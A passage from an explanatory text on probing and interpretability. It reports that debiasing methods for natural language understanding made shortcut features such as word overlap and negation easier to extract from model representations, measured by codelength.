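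But reducing a model's reliance on a feature doesn't necessarily make the feature harder to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) used codelength to study two shortcuts in sentence-comparison tasks, namely how many words the sentences share and whether they contain a negation. Debiasing methods are meant to stop a model from relying on such shortcuts, but they made the shortcuts easier to extract from its representations. If the methods did reduce reliance, a shorter code went with less reliance, the opposite of what Lovering and colleagues found. A possible reason is that a model may need to detect a shortcut to correct for it.
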